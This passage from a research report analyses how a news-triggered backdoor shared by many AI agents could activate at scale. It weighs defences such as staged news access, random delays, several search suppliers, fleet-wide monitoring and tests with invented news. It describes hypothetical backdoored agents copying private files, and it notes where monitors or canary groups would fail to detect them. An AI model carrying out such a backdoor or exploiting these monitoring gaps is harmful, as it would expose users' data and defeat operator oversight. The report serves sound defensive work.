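Their estimates probably overstate how alike individual agents would be in practice, because averaging five responses removes much of the randomness that would make two agents act differently. A high correlation between residuals also doesn't necessarily mean that the models share a mistake, since residuals include sensible reactions to trends and analysts' opinions. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs and the results are less certain than they would be with 21 independent observations.

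### Giving every agent the same false commentary

Ross and colleagues also placed language models in a simulated market for a single share. Its true value rose from 100 to 120 after about a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The models traded alongside simple programs that bought and sold at random. The models' similarity helped when they had accurate information, because the price stayed closer to the true value as models made up more of the market.

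The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's context in every round. In one version, the comments were generic and conflicting. In the other, they all claimed that the agents' estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure.

With the false commentary, the price was further from the true value when more language models joined the market. When these models made up the whole market, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order moved the price in the right direction when the commentary was generic, but with the false commentary the share that did so fell to 68% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

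This experiment is the closest to Franklin and colleagues' example of a systemic trap, in which a headline makes financial agents sell together. But the commentary contained an instruction as well as a false claim, so the agents may partly have been following the instruction. Each simulation also used only one language model, so the results don't show whether a mixture of models would have done better.

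The experiment only indirectly supports the claim in the paper's title. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models and had the lowest share of correct orders, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The main evidence about capability comes from the separate test of correlations, which didn't involve a market.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion from theory. They treat a shared model as a common source of risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. They represent a faulty update as a trigger that affects a whole fleet at a time set from outside, which is close to the case of a backdoor and a news event. Their numbers are illustrative, however, so the theory describes the form of the risk but not its size.

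A backdoor would make agents much more alike than these models were, because every copy of the affected model would contain the same rule. The model's developer would also matter more than in the correlation test, since other companies' models would normally lack the backdoor.

Every agent in the simulation received the commentary in the same round. The results therefore cover how agents react once they have a report, but not the delays that would make real agents receive it at different times.

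### Where markets are a poor guide

Trading firms pay for direct feeds and build programs that react in milliseconds because the first to sell gets the best price. By contrast, an agent that writes a morning summary gains nothing by starting a second earlier. In the timing model, half-hourly checks through a single search provider spread the middle 80% of activations over 24 minutes, whereas United's shares fell from about $12 to $3 in three minutes.

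Prices also connect traders to each other. A sale lowers the price, which sets off stop-loss orders and leads other traders to sell, even if none of them has seen the news. Most agents aren't connected in this way. If an agent that edits spreadsheets activates, an agent that books travel for someone else won't usually notice. Agents that trade or share a message board are exceptions.

Because of this feedback, the size of a market move is a poor measure of how many machines read the report. Programmers and traders told Rogow that a fairly small firm could have caused the 2013 crash. A few early sellers may have been enough, with everyone else following the price. If agents don't affect one another, each would have to encounter the news itself before acting on it, so the speed of a crash can't be used to estimate how quickly thousands of such agents would learn of an event.

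The harm from a false report may also be harder to undo when agents act on it than when traders do. Traders can buy back the shares they sold once the report is denied, and in 2013 the Dow returned to its earlier level within a few minutes. If a backdoored agent sent private files to a stranger after reading a false report, a correction wouldn't undo the disclosure.

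## Ways to delay or spread exposure, and what they cost

Operators can influence when their agents read about an event, which sources the agents use and what they are allowed to do next. Companies already use some of these controls for other purposes, such as protecting data and servers. No public account found so far describes an operator using them to contain a hidden behaviour that news sets off.

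| Measure | Effect on timing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cached-only search | Mostly a common delay | In use, for data handling |
| Lists of allowed sites | Removes some routes to the news | In use, to limit network access |
| Random delays in scheduled checks | Private delays, usually of minutes | In use, to avoid overloading servers |
| Different search suppliers for different agents | Separates groups if index lags differ | Inferred |
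| Staged access to news | A small group reads the news first | In use for software updates; inferred for news |
| Monitoring | None until it detects a fault | Proposed for single agents; inferred for whole fleets |
| A pause on risky actions | Delays the harm but not the exposure | In use on stock exchanges; inferred for agents |
| Tests with invented news | None, as they take place before release | Inferred |

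"Inferred" means that the idea follows from the timing model or from practice in other fields, without a published proposal for AI agents.

### Later news for everyone

An organisation can restrict its agents to stored pages or to a list of allowed sites. OpenAI intends its offline search for organisations with strict rules on governance and data handling, and it is the default for some regulated organisations. OpenAI recommends live search for research on the latest information.

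If every agent reads stored pages that are six hours old, the burst of backdoor activations comes six hours later and is just as large, unless someone discovers the backdoor in the meantime. Someone could discover it if other organisations run the same model with live search, because the backdoor would activate in their agents first.

Software developers debate a similar strategy, the dependency cooldown. Most programs rely on packages of code that other people publish online, and attackers sometimes put malicious code into a new version. A project with a cooldown doesn't install a version until it has been public for some minimum time. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten such attacks. Eight gave attackers a window of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided them.

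Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait to install new package versions rely on others to be hit first. The objection is stronger for news. Security companies such as Datadog can scan a package for malicious code before anyone installs it, but a backdoor that responds to news becomes visible only when an affected model reads the report. If every operator delayed news by the same six hours, nobody would get a warning.

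Waiting has drawbacks even when nothing is wrong. The blogger insanitybit (2025) points out in *On dependency cooldowns* that cooldowns also delay bug fixes and security patches. If news were delayed in the same way, an agent that maintains a company's servers would learn late about a newly discovered flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

A list of allowed sites without any news outlets keeps out more news, but agents then answer questions about current events much less accurately, as they do without search. A list with only one or two news outlets increases source overlap, because every agent depends on the same outlets.

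### Random delays in scheduled checks

Claude Code and OpenClaw add random delays of at most 30 minutes, which are too short to help much with containment, and OpenClaw lets owners turn its delay off.

Suppose all agents would otherwise check for news at the same moment, but each instead waits a random time of up to W hours. If operators need R hours after the first activation to hold back the rest, a share R/W of the agents will read the report before the hold takes effect, or all of them if R is longer than W.

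| Longest random delay | Average delay | Share exposed with a one-hour response | Share exposed with a six-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 12.5% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 4.2% | 25% |

An eight-hour spread is practical for some jobs. Under GitHub's draft standard, a developer can write "daily between 9:00 and 17:00", and the software picks a minute in that range. But a morning summary that arrives at 16:00 has lost much of its value. Some tasks would also still run at the same time under the draft, because a task set for "every 2 days" always runs at midnight.

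AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* suggests adding random delays to all timers and periodic jobs. It reports that customers' servers often sent requests together, in the first few seconds of a minute or just after midnight. AWS keeps each machine's delay the same from run to run so that engineers can recognise a recurring fault more easily. If each agent had a fixed delay, the same agents would always read the news first, and operators would know which to watch.

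Delaying scheduled checks doesn't change when agents receive news through a feed or by email. To spread out those deliveries, an operator would have to hold each item for a different length of time for each agent.

### Several search suppliers

An operator could also give groups of agents different search providers. In the earlier example with three providers, an operator who needed an hour after the first activation to hold agents back would save the 20,000 whose index added the report after two hours. If the three lags were 10, 12 and 15 minutes, the operator would save none.

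An operator would have to measure how far each supplier's index lags, and the lags could change without notice. The protection also depends on one index being slow, so the agents that use it get news late on ordinary days too. Each extra supplier adds contract and engineering costs, and some may return worse results. Using several suppliers protects more dependably against a planted page, which may rank highly in one index and be missing from another.

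### Letting a small group read first

Many software companies release an update to a few machines, check for problems and then extend it to the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the first group the "canary". Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) lists staged updates among the company's core practices.

The security company CrowdStrike released new versions of its software gradually, but it used to release the data files for recognising threats to all customers at once. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file reached about 8.5 million Windows devices in those 78 minutes. Delay protected the computers that connected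 only after the withdrawal.

AI companies could make the same mistake with news. A developer can release a model to a few users first, but a backdoor triggered by a future event stays inactive throughout that trial. When the event happens, the news reaches every agent without first being tested on a few. CrowdStrike now releases its data files in stages too, with an observation period after each stage, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

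Suppose 1% of 100,000 agents get news as soon as it is available, and the others get it two hours later. The first 1,000 read a report of the trigger event and activate. If the operator recognises the fault within one hour, it has at least another hour to block the news or withdraw the model before the other 99,000 agents read the report.

If the other agents check every half-hour at random times, the total depends on how long the operator takes to recognise the fault and hold them back:

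| Time from the first group's access | Agents exposed |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | 1,000 |
| 2 hours 15 minutes | 50,500 |
| 2 hours 30 minutes or more | 100,000 |

One hour is optimistic for any fault less obvious than a crash. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of programming tools, at 22:32 UTC. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* reports that the package registry npm learned of them at 02:44, more than four hours later. Before npm removed them, they stole keys and other credentials from thousands of developers. A two-hour head start would have been long enough to catch CrowdStrike's fault but not the Nx attack.

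### Faults that a small group doesn't reveal

A canary release typically starts with 1% of traffic or less and is meant to find crashes and error spikes, not subtle changes, according to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*. A backdoor could cause damage that is much harder to notice. Suppose activated agents copy private files in small amounts, and nobody notices for three days. If the main group reads the news two hours after the first group, it will have been copying files for about 70 hours by the time anyone notices.

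Google recommends that a trial last at least as long as one complete piece of work, such as encoding a video. Nobody knows how long a trial must last to reveal a hidden behaviour. A three-day head start for the trial group would have caught this behaviour in time, but the main group would then get all its news three days late.

A delay between reading the news and misbehaving is less of a problem than a delay in discovering the misbehavior. If every agent misbehaved exactly three days after reading the report, the first group would still start two hours before the rest. The operator could use those two hours to withdraw the model, but blocking the news would no longer help because all the agents would have already read it.

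The signs may also be rare. If each activated agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing something noticeable during the two hours, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 does. A first group of 5,000 would reduce this to less than 1%, but it would expose five times as many agents.

Operators also need to measure the first group separately. Google gives the example of a faulty update that makes 20% of requests fail. If 5% of traffic goes to the update, the failure rate for the whole service is only 1%, which engineers might mistake for ordinary errors.

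Even separate measurements can mislead, because a major story changes what properly working agents do. After an airport closes, agents that have read the news rebook flights, while those that haven't do nothing. An operator could give the news at the same time to agents that run on another company's model. If only one model's agents behaved strangely, the news alone would probably not explain it. No public test found so far uses this comparison.

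### Leaks and costs

News can leak from the first group to the others through shared notes or a message board, and users can paste an article into a conversation. If 2% of the 99,000 held-back agents received the news in these ways within two hours, another 1,980 would be exposed, nearly twice as many as in the first group. Staged access would still protect about 97,000.

The biggest drawback is that 99% of agents get their news late every day, as a precaution against an event that may never come. This would matter little for an agent that edits spreadsheets. Cloudflare had two global outages in late 2025, one of which affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). Cloudflare concluded afterwards that the ability to change its whole network almost instantly was often useful but "rarely necessary". But an agent that trades shares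 or issues storm warnings can't wait two hours. The operator could exempt it from the delay and limit what it may do without approval.

Staging also takes a lot of engineering. Cloudflare needed more than six months for a programme that included safer configuration changes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* adds that such work slows development and that its benefits are hard to see when it succeeds.

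News is harder to release in stages than software because it arrives continuously. Google advises running one trial at a time because several are hard to track at once. A two-hour delay would mean testing many stories at once, so an operator might know that something was wrong without knowing which story had caused it. Knowing that something was wrong would be enough to justify holding back all of them.

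### Watching the whole fleet

Franklin and colleagues proposed monitors that look for a change in one agent's behaviour. A fleet-wide monitor could also detect a change that is too small to notice in any single agent but appears in many at once.

Suppose that in a normal hour 100 of 100,000 agents do something suspicious, such as sending files to an address they have never used. An alarm goes off when the count for the past hour reaches 140. If agents act independently, the standard deviation is about 10, so chance alone would rarely set off the alarm. If 1% of activated agents immediately do something suspicious, the alarm goes off after about 4,000 activations.

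With half-hourly checks through a single index, 3,333 agents activate each minute, and the alarm goes off after just over a minute. With daily checks at random times, it goes off after 58 minutes. If operators then need ten minutes to stop the fleet, about 37,000 agents have activated with half-hourly checks and 4,700 with daily checks.

Spreading agents too far apart can hide the fault, though. If the activations were spread evenly over a week, they would add only six suspicious cases an hour, and this alarm would probably miss them. A monitor that counted cases over a day would be more likely to catch them but would respond more slowly.

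Real agents also react to the same news, so a major story could set off a false alarm. Google warns that operators may ignore or switch off a system that produces too many of them.

After an alarm, software could pause payments, file transfers and other risky actions while still letting agents read, much as stock exchanges halt trading while traders can still follow the news. In United's case, Nasdaq's halt came seven minutes after the share price hit its low, so a pause would have to be automatic to stop a fast burst of actions. Software engineers use "circuit breakers" that stop all requests to a service once errors pass a threshold. AWS cautions that these are hard to test and can lengthen recovery. With agents, a false alarm would stop the whole fleet's work at once.

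### Tests with invented news

Developers could look for a backdoor before release by showing a model invented reports dated after its cutoff and comparing its behaviour with and without them. This wouldn't delay anyone's news. If a share g of plausible stories would set off the backdoor, the probability that at least one of m independently chosen stories does so is

1 − (1 − g)^m

If each story has a 0.1% chance of triggering a backdoor, testing 3,000 stories gives a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. A backdoor tied to one event would probably go undetected, and so might one that activates only if the model believes the report.

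Copies of real work would be more convincing. Google describes "traffic teeing", in which a test system receives copies of real requests and engineers discard its responses. Before releasing news to the real agents, an operator could give it to copies of them working on the same users' tasks, and block the copies' actions. No user would then have to be in the first group, which partly answers Paterson's objection. But Google warns that copied traffic is a poor test for systems that keep a changing state. A copied agent whose emails are blocked would get no replies, so its situation would soon differ from the real agent's.
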